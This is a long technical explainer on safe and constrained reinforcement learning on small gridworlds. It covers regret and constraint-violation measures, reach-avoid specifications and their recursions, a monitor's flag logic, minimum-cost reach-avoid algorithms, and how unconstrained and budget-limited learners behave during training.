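| SUCBVI | 150 | 2,590 | 1,546 |
| MVP-V with filter | 45,989 | 46,756 | 3,005 |
| MVP-V | 31,238 | 34,020 | 2,816 |

SVAE lowered strong regret by 44.9% and violation by 7.7% compared with SUCBVI. The reduction in violation was small but consistent, averaging about 120 with a standard deviation of 45 across the eight versions, whereas the reduction in regret averaged 1,162 with a standard deviation of 947. Since both methods use the same filter, it makes sense that the difference in planning affected return more than safety.

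SVAE's expected violation fell from 0.383 per episode in the first 500 episodes to 0.047 in the last 500. A single unsafe action has an excess of only 0.1 to 0.25, so an average of 0.047 still means one unsafe action every two to five episodes.

### When the return is too high

In the last 500 episodes, SVAE's policies had an average return of 10.553, compared with 10.476 for the safe optimum. Only a policy that breaks the constraint can have a higher expected return than the safe optimum, so at least some of SVAE's policies must have broken it. MVP-V, which ignores costs, had a return of 11.206 and an expected violation of 0.296 per episode.

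The negative signed regret in the table has the same explanation. SVAE's strong regret of 1,428 counts only the episodes in which its policy did worse than the safe optimum. Its signed regret is −2,406, so in other episodes its policies must have exceeded the safe optimum's return by a combined 3,834, and they broke the constraint in every one of those episodes. Ranking the methods by signed regret would reward part of this excess return.

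Pandit and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a policy can beat the safe optimum only in rounds where it exceeds the budget, and by at most the optimal Lagrange multiplier times the excess. On the six-cell grid, the multiplier is 2. An agent that always crosses exceeds a budget of 0.25 by 0.75, so it can gain at most 1.5. Its return of 8 reaches that limit, since the safe optimum is 6.5.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a similar outcome on a small chain of states where the policy with the highest reward breaks the constraint. Over 32,000 steps, one existing method had negative regret and would have looked like the best method on a plot of regret alone, but its violation grew in proportion to the number of steps.

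An expected return above the safe optimum shows that the agent violates the constraint, but a return below it doesn't show that the agent is safe. The agent may be both unsafe and inefficient, as MVP-V was over most of its training. The test requires the expected return because an average over a few sampled episodes can exceed the safe optimum by luck.

### Keeping a margin below the budget

Strong violation is difficult to control because a learner can't undo its early mistakes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs via Decaying Safety Margins* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, an algorithm that sets its target below the budget by a margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent learns about the environment. On the six-cell grid with a budget of 0.25, a margin of 0.05 would lower the target to 0.2. The best policy would then cross in 20%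 of episodes and return 6.4 instead of 6.5.

The margin has to cover the learner's errors in each episode. Earlier analyses of signed violation only required the margins to add up to at least as much as the errors, so a large margin in one episode could offset a large error in another. Strong violation doesn't allow this offsetting. Zuo, Wang and He therefore shrink the margin no faster than their error bounds shrink. They also use regularisation, including an entropy bonus, to dampen oscillations that might otherwise carry the policy past the margin.

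FlexDOME has a proven bound on total strong violation that stays almost constant as the number of episodes T grows, apart from logarithmic factors. Two earlier methods with guarantees for the last policy have bounds that grow as T^0.93 and T^(6/7). If training lasts 64 times as long, those bounds increase about 48-fold and 35-fold, while FlexDOME's barely changes.

The tradeoff is that FlexDOME's margin shrinks slowly, roughly as T^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. Its bound on strong regret also grows faster, as T^(5/6), compared with T^(1/2) for methods whose guarantees cover only the average of their policies.

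A nearly constant total can still be large. The proof allows an initial phase in which the margin may be too big for any policy to satisfy, and it assumes the worst possible violation in each of those episodes. The length of this phase doesn't depend on T but increases with the size of the problem. The guarantee also covers only each policy's expected cost, so single episodes can exceed the budget even after the policy meets the constraint.

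Zuo, Wang and He tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode, using five seeds. When the agent also had to estimate the budget from noisy observations, FlexDOME was the only one of three methods to keep its violation near zero. With a fixed budget, it was still the safest, but its return was slightly lower than that of the strongest alternative. The oscillations returned when regularisation was removed.

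These tests used the theoretical margin multiplied by 0.00001, because the full margin was too cautious and slowed learning. The results therefore support the overall design but don't test the margin for which the guarantee holds.

### How many episodes are enough

In empirical work, researchers usually estimate safety by running the trained agent and counting violations. If a policy violates a constraint with probability p in each independent episode, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 episodes is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. After 300 episodes without a violation, researchers can therefore rule out only violation rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

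An average cost close to the budget, where the safe optimum usually lies, is also hard to verify. On the six-cell grid with a budget of 0.25, the safe optimum's average cost over 100 episodes exceeds 0.25 about 45% of the time by chance. Estimating its cost to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 7,200 episodes.

Rare accidents with large costs make an agent's average cost even harder to estimate. The Conveyor Belt agent that breaks the vase in 1% of episodes has an average cost of 0.47, but there is a 37% chance that 100 test episodes contain no accident, in which case the researcher would estimate its cost as 0.

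These calculations apply only to a fixed policy, so they don't cover training episodes, during which the policy keeps changing. They also don't show how reliably an algorithm produces safe policies, which has to be measured across training runs. If five runs with different seeds all produce safe agents, up to 45% of future runs could still produce unsafe ones, at the same level of confidence. MASA's tabular tutorial recommends using several seeds and confidence intervals for real comparisons. Its own demonstration, described as a check that the code works, trains each algorithm for only 20 steps and evaluates it on one episode.

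On a small grid with known transition probabilities, a researcher can avoid sampling error by calculating the expected cost of a policy π directly. Let V(s) be the expected cost from state s until the end of the episode. It is 0 at the goal, and for every other state:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The six-cell grid gives five such equations with five unknowns. If one move in ten slips and there is no step limit, the detour policy has an expected cost of about 0.0754.

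The other measures require small changes to the model. To get the probability of any unsafe event, the researcher ends the episode when the agent first enters the hazard. For the same policy, this probability is about 0.0727, slightly less than the expected cost because the agent occasionally enters the hazard more than once or fails to leave it immediately. Estimating the probability to within 0.001 by sampling would take about 260,000 episodes. To get the share of episodes over budget, the researcher adds the running cost to the state.

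Zuo, Stradi and colleagues combined both approaches. They calculated regret from exact policy values, so a return of 10.553 against a safe optimum of 10.476 is evidence of a violation rather than a lucky sample. They measured cumulative violation along the paths the agent took, but used the true mean cost of each action instead of the noisy costs the agent observed. Exact evaluation doesn't remove the variation between training runs, so they still needed the five seeds.

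## How reach-avoid specifications differ from maximising reward

On the six-cell grid with a one-in-ten chance of slipping and no step limit, an agent that follows the detour enters the hazard before reaching the goal in about 7.3% of episodes. In the other 92.7%, it reaches the goal without touching the hazard. This 92.7% is the policy's reach-avoid probability. Under a reach-avoid specification, only this probability matters, regardless of how long the agent takes or what return it earns.

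### Hitting times and "until"

The hitting time of a set of states is the first step at which the agent is in that set, or infinity if it never gets there. Let T_goal and T_unsafe be the hitting times of the target set and the unsafe set. An episode meets the reach-avoid specification if:

T_goal < ∞ and T_goal < T_unsafe

On the six-cell grid without slips, the route through the hazard has T_unsafe = 1 and T_goal = 2, so it fails. The detour has T_goal = 4 and T_unsafe = ∞, so it passes. An agent that stands still fails because its T_goal is infinite. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition for target and unsafe sets that don't overlap: the agent reaches the target after finitely many steps, and no state up to and including its arrival there is unsafe.

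Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing sequences of states, has an operator for this:

(not unsafe) until goal

In LTL, the formula "p until q" holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it. Because q has to happen, this is stricter than everyday English, where somebody can wait until the bus comes even if it never does.

In their tutorial, Goodall and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Any violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps as a "bad prefix", a beginning that no continuation can repair. Entering the hazard before the goal is a bad prefix for the reach-avoid specification. Standing still for any finite number of steps is not, because the agent could still set off for the goal. The part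 of LTL that the tutorial uses for safety constraints therefore excludes "until". With a step limit, every violation shows up in finite time, because an agent that hasn't reached the goal when time runs out has failed.

The tutorial's running example, a small Pac-Man game, has a slightly different requirement: the agent must always avoid the ghost and eventually collect the food. An agent that eats the food and then runs into the ghost fails this requirement but satisfies "no ghost until food". The two requirements are equivalent if the episode ends when the agent collects the food.

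The reach-avoid set contains every state from which the agent can meet the specification. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer can't find this set by solving the reach and avoid problems separately. If a hazard blocks the corridor between the start and the goal, the agent can reach the goal or stay out of the hazard, but it can't do both. An agent can also meet the specification from a state where it can't avoid failure forever. For example, a courier with ten steps of battery left, no charger and a customer six steps away will eventually run out of battery, but can deliver the parcel first.

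### Computing the best probability

Let V(s) be the highest reach-avoid probability that any policy can achieve from state s. It satisfies a simple recursion:

- V(s) = 1 if s is in the target set
- V(s) = 0 if s is in the unsafe set
- V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) otherwise

The calculation uses no rewards or costs. The hazard on the six-cell grid has a value of 0, even though the agent could still reach the goal from there, because entering the hazard already counts as failure. When one move in ten slips, the recursion gives the start a value of about 0.927, so no policy does better than the detour.

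The recursion can have more than one solution. Suppose walls cut the agent off from the goal in a room without hazards. If every cell in the room had a value of 0.7, each cell's best successor would also have a value of 0.7, and the equations would hold, although the true probability is 0. To get the right answer, a solver can start with 0 everywhere except the target and apply the recursion repeatedly. After k rounds, each value is the best probability of success within k steps. On the six-cell grid without slips, the target's value spreads backwards along the detour:

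| Steps left | Start | Bottom left | Bottom middle | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Correct values still don't guarantee a correct policy. With no step limit, all four safe cells have a value of 1. From the start, moving down and pushing against the wall both leave the agent in a cell with a value of 1. Both actions are therefore greedy, meaning that they lead to the highest available value, so a greedy agent could push against the wall forever. It could also walk back and forth along the bottom row. In either case it would never reach the goal, even though at every step it could still do so with certainty.

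When the agent maximises return with a penalty of −1 per step, useful and wasted steps rarely tie, since each wasted step lowers the return. For reach-avoid, the designer has to break the ties. One way is to keep track of the steps left. If the agent is at the start with four steps left, moving down leads to a value of 1 with three steps left, while pushing against the wall leads to a value of 0. The agent may still waste time when it has more steps left. Another way is to consider only paths made up of greedy actions and follow a shortest one to the target.

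If the episode ends when the agent enters an unsafe state, a reach-avoid problem becomes one of reaching the target with the highest probability. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites the standard result that a single deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal for such problems from every starting state, so the agent doesn't need to randomise. A cost budget, by contrast, can force it to randomise.

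### Replacing the probability with a margin

Hsu and colleagues work with systems that have no random slips, where the agent either can or can't meet the specification. Their recursion uses two functions of the state. The target function l is negative inside the target set, and the failure function g is positive inside the unsafe set. Lower values are better, the opposite of a return:

V(s) = max { g(s), min { l(s), minₐ V(s′) } }

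Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. The inner part takes the better of being at the target now and reaching it later. The outer maximum makes a failure override any later success. A state belongs to the reach-avoid set if V(s) ≤ 0.

On the six-cell grid, let l be −1 at the goal and +1 elsewhere, and let g be +1 in the hazard and −1 elsewhere. The goal's value is −1, which passes unchanged to the bottom right cell and along the detour to the start. The hazard's value is +1 because g overrides the −1 that the agent could reach from there.

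With graded functions, the value measures how narrowly the agent avoids failure. Suppose that l is −3 at the goal and positive elsewhere, and that g is −0.5 next to a hazard and −2.5 three cells away. A route that passes next to a hazard has a value of −0.5, and one that always stays three cells away has a value of −2.5. Passing next to five hazards is no worse than passing next to one, because the recursion keeps only the worst moment, whereas a return or a cumulative cost would count all five.

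This recursion has the same problem with ties, and it also isn't a contraction. A contraction brings any two sets of guessed values closer together by at least a fixed factor in every round, so repeated updates converge to a single answer from any starting point. Standard proofs for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, rely on this property. Hsu and colleagues restore it with a discount γ:

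V(s) = (1 − γ) max { l(s), g(s) } + γ max { g(s), min { l(s), minₐ V(s′) } }

In the discounted formulation, 1 − γ is interpreted as the probability that the episode stops immediately, in which case only the current state counts. With the ±1 values, a cell n safe steps from the goal has a value of 1 − 2γⁿ. Cells further away have higher values, so an agent that picks the lowest value no longer stands still.

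The discount also makes the test conservative. A cell n steps from the goal passes only if γⁿ is at least one half. The start of the six-cell grid is four steps from the goal. With γ = 0.9, its value is about −0.31 and it passes. With γ = 0.8, its value is about +0.18, so the test rejects it even though the agent can certainly succeed from there. The test can accept cells up to six steps from the goal with γ = 0.9 and up to 68 steps with γ = 0.99. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted set never includes a state outside the true reach-avoid set and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

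The range also depends on the scale of the two functions. If l is +0.1 instead of +1 outside the goal, the range for γ = 0.9 grows from 6 steps to 22. The true reach-avoid set is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the functions' signs.

### Two routes across the island

When moves can fail, an agent that maximises return may choose a different route from one that maximises reach-avoid probability. In Island Navigation, for example, the agent receives −1 per step, 49 for reaching the goal and −50 for entering the water, which ends the episode. The actual grid has no random moves, so suppose a windy version offers two routes, each risky only on its last step.

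| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2 | 12 |
| Chance of drowning | 10% | 1% |
| Return on reaching the goal | 48 | 38 |
| Return on drowning | −51 | −61 |
| Expected return | 38.1 | 37.01 |
| Reach-avoid probability | 90% | 99% |

An agent that maximises return takes the short route, where it drowns ten times as often as it would on the long route. This is the correct behaviour to learn from these rewards. The long route raises the chance of success by nine percentage points, and replacing a drowning with a success adds 49 + 50 = 99 points, so the expected gain is 0.09 × 99 = 8.91 points. This is less than the ten points lost on the long route's ten extra steps.

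The designer could reverse the ranking by raising the water penalty W above about 62, so that 0.09 × (49 + W) exceeds 10. This threshold depends on the map, as it did for the hazard penalty on the six-cell grid, but it also depends on the risks. If the long route were still ten steps longer but raised the chance of success by only one percentage point, the threshold would be 951.

A designer who doesn't know the map might choose an enormous penalty W to be safe, but the penalty can also be too large. The long route's expected return is 37.51 − 0.01W, while an agent that can wait somewhere dry until the 300-step limit earns −300 without any risk. Once W exceeds about 33,750, waiting has the higher return, so the agent never sets off. On this map, maximising return gives the route with the highest reach-avoid probability only if the penalty is between about 62 and 33,750.

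### Whether a reward can express the specification

Hsu and colleagues also give a more general reason for their min-max recursion, saying that a sum of rewards over time is unsuitable for encoding requirements of this kind. Strictly speaking, this claim is too strong. A designer can remove the step and water penalties and give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal safely and 0 otherwise. The expected return then equals the reach-avoid probability, which is 0.9 for the short route and 0.99 for the long one.

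Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, prove that this works for randomly disturbed systems with a fixed time horizon. Their proof uses a success indicator, a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and needs three things:

- The target and unsafe sets are absorbing, so an agent that enters either one stays there.
- The state includes the time left.
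- The indicator pays only once, at the end of the horizon, if the agent is in the target set.

Their systems move through continuous space, but the argument looks only at separate time steps, so it also applies to a grid.

If the hazard is absorbing, the agent can't earn the reward after a failure. On the ordinary six-cell grid, the agent can walk on from the hazard to the goal, so with a reward of 1 at the goal it would earn the same reward by the hazard route as by the detour. To prevent this, a designer can end the episode when the agent enters the hazard, or add one bit to the state that records whether the agent has been there and give the reward only if it hasn't.

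The best action can depend on the time left. On the windy island, an agent with 12 or more steps left should take the long route, which gives a 99% chance of success. With two to 11 steps left, only the short route still reaches the goal in time, so the best chance is 90%. A policy can't make this switch unless it observes the time left.

Discounting breaks the equivalence. If success after n steps counts as γⁿ, the two routes have these values:

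| Discount γ | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| 0.995 | 0.891 | 0.932 |
| 0.99 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| 0.95 | 0.812 | 0.535 |

The long route has the higher value only if γ exceeds about 0.9905. At 0.99, the discount that Leike and colleagues used for training, an agent that maximises the discounted indicator chooses the route on which it drowns ten times as often. Goodall and colleagues warn that, for LTL objectives in general, discounted learning often changes the problem instead of maximising the probability of satisfying the formula. Hoshino and Nakahira note that learners can use a discount of 1 with their indicator, because each episode gives a reward at most once and the return can't exceed 1.

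A small step penalty has a similar effect. If each step has a penalty of b and success gives a reward of 1, the ten extra steps on the long route subtract 10b from the return, and the added chance of success adds 0.09 to the expected return. The ranking is correct only if b is below 0.009.

The remaining part of the objection is practical. An undiscounted success indicator gives the agent no signal until it first reaches the goal. With graded functions, Hsu and colleagues' recursion can assign different values to near and wide misses before any success. But these values are margins, and on a grid with slips they don't give the probability of success.

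### What a cost budget leaves out

A cost budget limits unsafe events but doesn't require the agent to arrive anywhere, so standing still satisfies it. The two kinds of constraint are equivalent if every episode ends in the goal or the hazard. If drowning has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the reach-avoid probability is then 1 minus the expected cost. An expected-cost budget of 0.05 therefore allows the same policies as a required reach-avoid probability of 95%. On the windy island, the optimal policy under either constraint takes the long route in five episodes out of nine and the short route in the rest, and has an expected return of about 37.5.

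Timeouts separate the two constraints, because the probabilities of three outcomes now add up to 1:

P(goal) + P(unsafe) + P(timeout) = 1

Suppose an agent drowns in 1% of its episodes, reaches the goal in 49% and wanders until the step limit in the other 50%. Its expected cost is 0.01, within a budget of 0.05, but its reach-avoid probability is only 49%. Tightening the budget wouldn't help, because timing out incurs no cost.

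Excluding episodes that timed out would give this agent a success rate of 98% (49 out of 50). If the specification has a deadline, every timeout is a failure and belongs in the total. If it has no deadline, the outcome of a timed-out episode is unknown, so the measured success rate is a lower estimate of what the policy would achieve with more time.

The step limit is therefore part of the specification. On the windy island, a limit of ten steps reduces the long route's reach-avoid probability from 99% to 0. The route's expected cost also falls, because the agent never reaches the risky last step.

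### What MASA's monitor records

MASA's reach-avoid monitor stores three flags, all of which start as false in each episode:

- "reached" becomes true when the target label first appears.
- "violated" becomes true when the unsafe label first appears.
- "satisfied" becomes true if, at any step, "reached" is true and "violated" is still false.

None of the flags returns to false before the next episode. The order of events therefore matters:

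| Labels, in order | "reached" | "violated" | "satisfied" | "Until" formula | Never unsafe and eventually at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, goal | yes | no | 1 | true | true |
| none, unsafe, goal | yes | yes | 0 | false | false |
| none, goal, unsafe | yes | yes | 1 | true | false |
| none, goal and unsafe together | yes | yes | 0 | true | false |
| none until the time limit | no | no | 0 | false | false |

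In the third row, the agent reaches the goal safely and then enters an unsafe state. The episode ends with "violated" and "satisfied" both true. This agrees with the "until" formula, which places no condition on what happens after the agent reaches the target, but not with the monitor's documentation, which describes eventually reaching the target while never visiting an unsafe state.

On Island Navigation and Sokoban, the agent can't reach an unsafe state after reaching the target if the goal is the target, because the episode ends there. This can happen on Conveyor Belt if, for example, a researcher makes "vase_off_belt" the target and "vase_broken" the unsafe label. The agent can push the vase off the belt, then push it back on and let it break. The monitor would still report success, although it would output a cost of 1 at every step from then on. The researcher can require the vase to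 stay intact by counting only episodes in which "reached" is true and "violated" is false.

The fourth row concerns a cell that is both a target and unsafe. An episode that reaches this cell succeeds under the formula, since "until" requires safety only before the target. The monitor sets "reached" and "violated" in the same update, so "satisfied" stays false, even if the agent later visits a safe target. The episode also fails under Hsu and colleagues' definition, which requires the moment of arrival to be safe too. This overlap can easily happen by accident. If a goal lay one step from the water and a researcher used Island Navigation's "danger" label as the unsafe one, the goal would carry both labels and every episode would fail.

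Label names can also cause errors. The monitor's environment wrapper checks for "target" and "unsafe" unless the researcher specifies other names. MASA's tour of constraints uses "goal" and "blue" for Colour Grid World. With the default names, the monitor would find neither label on that grid and would mark every episode as unsatisfied, even if the agent reached the goal and avoided blue.

Averaging "satisfied" over many episodes gives an estimate of the reach-avoid probability, which is the quantity in the specification.

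### Reaching the goal at the lowest cost

Many policies can have the same reach-avoid probability, so designers often add a cost to minimise, such as energy. The minimum-cost reach-avoid problem minimises cumulative cost subject to the constraint of reaching the goal safely, whereas a CMDP usually maximises reward subject to a limit on cumulative cost.

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) presents RC-PPO, an algorithm that solves the problem for systems without random moves. RC-PPO adds two variables to the state. One records whether the agent has entered an unsafe state, and the other, z, is the energy the agent may still use. Each step subtracts the energy it uses from z. The agent succeeds if it reaches the goal with z ≥ 0 and without having entered an unsafe state. The lowest possible cost is therefore the smallest starting value of z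 from which the agent can succeed.

Suppose that each step on the six-cell grid uses one unit of energy:

| Starting allowance | Through the hazard (2 steps) | Detour (4 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | fails, record not clean | fails, z = −1 |
| 4 | fails, record not clean | succeeds, z = 0 |
| 5 | fails, record not clean | succeeds, z = 1 |

RC-PPO finds the minimum cost, 4, in two phases. In the first, it draws a random allowance for each training run and learns one policy and one value function that take the allowance as an input. It trains them with a variant of PPO, a common learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In the second phase, it makes the policy always take its most likely action in each state and adjusts the value function to match. It then searches for the smallest allowance whose value still indicates success by repeatedly halving the range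 (bisection). Starting from a range of 0 to 20 on the six-cell grid, it would try 10, 5 and 2.5, and then close in on 4.

The usual alternative is a CMDP that rewards reaching the goal and sets a budget for energy. The objection from So and colleagues is that the designer has to guess this budget. On the six-cell grid, with an energy budget of 3, the agent cannot safely reach the goal in every episode. With a budget of 10 and no discounting, the agent can waste six steps without losing anything. Only a budget of 4 gives the right answer, and the designer would have to solve the problem first to know that number.

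On simulated robots and vehicles, RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as the best alternatives, with up to 57% lower cumulative cost. When So and colleagues searched over many reward coefficients for the standard method, no resulting policy matched RC-PPO's combination of cost and success, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

The method can give a safe policy and an unsafe one the same value if both miss the goal. The theory also assumes that moves never slip. If they can, an allowance that is sufficient for one run may not be for another, so the guarantee no longer applies, although RC-PPO still had the lowest cost when So and colleagues added noise.

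Pan and colleagues address random moves. They minimise cost while requiring a reach-avoid probability of at least p, and they use certificates, which are functions that never exceed the policy's true reach-avoid probability. A certificate of 0.8 at the start proves that the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time. The simplest one is a discounted version of the probability recursion for a fixed policy π:

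- v(s) = 1 in the target set
- v(s) = 0 in the unsafe set
- v(s) = γ Σₐ π(a | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) otherwise

Because of the discount, a success after n steps counts as γⁿ instead of 1, so the certificate can't overstate the probability of success but can be far too low. With γ = 0.99, a route that always succeeds after 300 steps has a certificate of only about 0.05. On the windy island, the certificates are 0.882 for the short route and 0.878 for the long one, as in the earlier table. If p were 0.88, the short route would pass despite its 10% risk, while the long route would fail with a risk of only 1%.

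Pan and colleagues' improved version combines the expected value of the next state with a min-max recursion like that of Hsu and colleagues:

V(s) = max { h(s), min { g(s), γ E[V(s′)] } }

In their notation, the failure function h equals M in the unsafe set and −M elsewhere, and the target function g equals −M in the target set and is positive elsewhere. If V(s) is negative, the reach-avoid probability is at least −V(s)/M. Drowning now counts against the agent instead of counting as 0. With γ = 0.99, the guaranteed probabilities on the windy island become about 0.784 for the short route and 0.869 for the long one. These are valid lower bounds on the true values of 0.9 and 0.99, and they now correctly rank the long route above the short one. The designer can also let g vary with distance from the target, which gives the agent some guidance before its first success.

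The discount still makes long routes look worse than they are. Pan and colleagues therefore divide by a compensation factor, the average of γⁿ over successful episodes. On the windy island, this gives 0.8 and 0.98, which are closer to the true probabilities. But the corrected number is no longer a certificate, because it may exceed the true probability. Their learning algorithm, RAPCPO, uses the corrected number, so the guarantee that inspired its training does not apply to it.

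The experiments show the same gap between the threshold and the agent's behaviour. With the threshold p set to 0.5, the algorithm's reach rates in four simulated environments were between 78% and 94%. Pan and colleagues attribute the excess to updates that both lower cost and improve reaching. When they varied p on one of the tasks, the agent barely moved at p = 0, and values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high reach rates at moderate cost. Above 0.7, cost rose sharply with little gain in reach rate. The threshold therefore works more like a tuning setting than an enforced limit. In two environments without noise, RAPCPO reached the goal in 78% and 89% of episodes, compared with 62% and 74% for RC-PPO after the same amount of training.

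On a small grid with a step limit and a fixed start, the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem can be posed as a CMDP using Hoshino and Nakahira's indicator. Both papers state that it can't be, which is true of the CMDPs they use for comparison, where reaching is rewarded and energy is limited. The designer instead gives each safe arrival a cost of −1 and sets a budget of −p, without discounting, and the linear programme minimises energy directly. On the windy island, with one unit of energy per step and p = 0.95, the solution mixes the two routes in the same proportions as before and uses about 7.6 units on average, compared with 12 for always taking the long route. Pan and colleagues' constraint is stricter, because it must hold from every state where some policy can satisfy it.

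### When there is no best policy

If the agent must reach the goal with certainty but has no deadline, a best policy may not exist. Zeitler and colleagues show this with three states: a junction, a reward cell that gives 1 per visit, and a goal that the agent can never leave. From the junction, the agent can move to the reward cell, which always leads back to the junction, or to the goal, where it earns nothing more. It must eventually reach the goal, but it can visit the reward cell any finite number of times first.

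With a discount of 0.9, an agent that makes k round trips before going to the goal earns:

| Round trips | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 3.09 |
| 10 | 4.16 |
| 20 | 4.67 |
| no limit | 4.74 |

No policy is the best among those that reach the goal, because an agent that makes k round trips first could always earn slightly more by making another. The agent can earn the full 4.74 only by going round forever, which breaks the constraint.

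This can't happen when the constraint is only to avoid unsafe states. Zeitler and colleagues cite an earlier result that an optimal policy then exists whenever the constraint is achievable, and that it can be deterministic and memoryless. The difference comes from bad prefixes. Entering the hazard would show up after finitely many steps, so if policies that never enter it get closer and closer to some limiting policy, that policy never enters it either. But policies that reach the goal later and later can approach one that never reaches it.

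Zeitler and colleagues state their result for ω-regular constraints, a broad class of requirements on infinite runs that includes safety, reaching a target, and visiting a state infinitely often. They also prove that, for any margin ε, an algorithm can find, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, a policy that satisfies the constraint with certainty and comes within ε of the highest achievable return. Such a policy either counts its steps or randomises. In the example, a deterministic agent without memory must go straight to the goal and earns 0. An agent that chooses the cell that gives reward 99% of the time and the goal 1% of the time reaches the goal with probability 1 and earns about 4.50.

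With a step limit, an optimal policy exists again. If the agent has 20 moves, the best policy is to make nine round trips and enter the goal on move 19, which earns about 4.03. The agent still delays as long as it can, which would be risky if moves could slip. A penalty for every step, as on the six-cell grid and in Island Navigation, removes the incentive to delay unless the agent can earn more than the penalty by staying.

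## What learning algorithms do on these grids

Unlike an exact solver, which is given the map in advance, a learning algorithm has to discover where the hazards are, often by entering them. Its constraint violations during training therefore matter as well as its final policy.

### Agents with no safety mechanism

The oldest results come from 2017, when Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, two algorithms with no way to handle constraints, on the original Island Navigation. A2C adjusts its action probabilities directly, with a bonus for keeping them varied. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and sometimes moves at random while it learns.

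Each algorithm trained for one million steps with 20 random seeds. Both learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. They could observe their distance from the water at every step, but they did not use it because nothing in their learning rules connects it to the choice of action.

The share of Rainbow's moves chosen at random fell from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 steps, so a full run included about 455,000 random moves. Reducing the share faster would probably have led to fewer accidents, but also fewer chances to find the goal.

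The learning rule matters too. Rainbow normally uses Q-learning, which estimates what an action is worth if the agent behaves perfectly afterwards. An alternative called Sarsa bases its estimate on how the agent actually behaves, including its random moves. Leike and colleagues compared the two on a grid where the agent can take a drink for a reward of 5, after which 90% of its moves are random. The Q-learning agent took the drink, while the Sarsa agent learned to avoid it. By the same logic, a Sarsa agent on the island should keep further from the water while it is still exploring.

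Success on one map also didn't carry over to a slightly different one. In another environment, agents learned to cross a lava lake by a bridge, which the researchers then moved by one cell. The average return on the new map was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

All the published curves leave out the worst five of the 20 runs because A2C was sometimes unstable. This makes the curves easier to read but hides how the agents behaved in those runs.

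### A cost limit in every state

A budget covers a whole episode, but an agent chooses one action at a time. In the 2020 experiments on the pit grid, Satija and colleagues therefore turned the budget into a check that the agent can apply in each cell:

average cost on the way here + expected cost from here on ≤ budget

The agent learns expected future cost the way it learns expected future reward. The new quantity is the average past cost, which Satija and colleagues call a backward value function because the agent learns it from the cells it has left instead of the cells it is heading for. The formula counts the current cell's cost only once.

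At each step, the algorithm:

1. estimates the future return and future cost of each action, and the past cost of reaching the current cell
2. removes every action that would take the total over the budget
3. picks the remaining action with the highest estimated return, apart from occasional random moves

If the policy as a whole is over budget, the algorithm stops trying to improve the return and makes updates that only reduce cost.

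Suppose the budget is 20, each pit costs 10, and the agent usually crosses one pit before reaching a certain cell. The algorithm then allows a route with one more pit but not two. However, the past cost is an average over all the ways of reaching the cell. If half the episodes arrive with a cost of 0 and half with a cost of 20, the average is still 10, so the agent may cross another pit in either case. Half the episodes then end at 10 and half at 30. The average of 20 is within the budget, but half the episodes cross three pits and exceed it.

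Satija and colleagues compared their method with an agent that ignores costs and with an older method based on Lyapunov functions. Like theirs, the Lyapunov method replaces the episode budget with limits in individual states. Its original version solves a linear programme at every update, and its guarantee requires knowing how close the starting policy is to the optimal one. The practical version replaces the linear programme with a single constant for all states.

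All three agents used Sarsa with small neural networks and trained for 200,000 episodes with 20 seeds. The current policy was tested every 1,000 episodes. The backward-value agent kept to the budget better than the Lyapunov agent but had a somewhat lower return. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table, so it is hard to tell how large either difference is.

Detours barely change the return on this grid, so a visible drop probably means that the agent reached the goal less often. Satija and colleagues describe the lower return as an expected tradeoff for safety, which is an incomplete explanation. Because the agent has only 144 possible positions, an exact solver could have shown how much the budget itself lowers the achievable return, but the paper does not include this comparison.

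The backward-value agent also exceeded the budget early in training. The paper proves that a policy within the budget stays within it after an update, but only if the update is small enough. The largest allowed change in the action probabilities of any state is:

(budget − current expected cost) / (2 × highest cost per step × episode length²)

For the pit grid, with a current cost of 0, the allowed change per update is 20 / (2 × 10 × 200²) = 0.000025. Switching completely from one action to another in a single cell would therefore take at least 40,000 updates. The allowed change shrinks to 0 as the policy uses up its budget. The agent in the experiment also started from a random policy that may have been over budget, so the proof may not apply to its early training. Satija and colleagues conclude that no agent can be completely safe while learning without some prior knowledge of the dangers.

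### Learning where the agent will go

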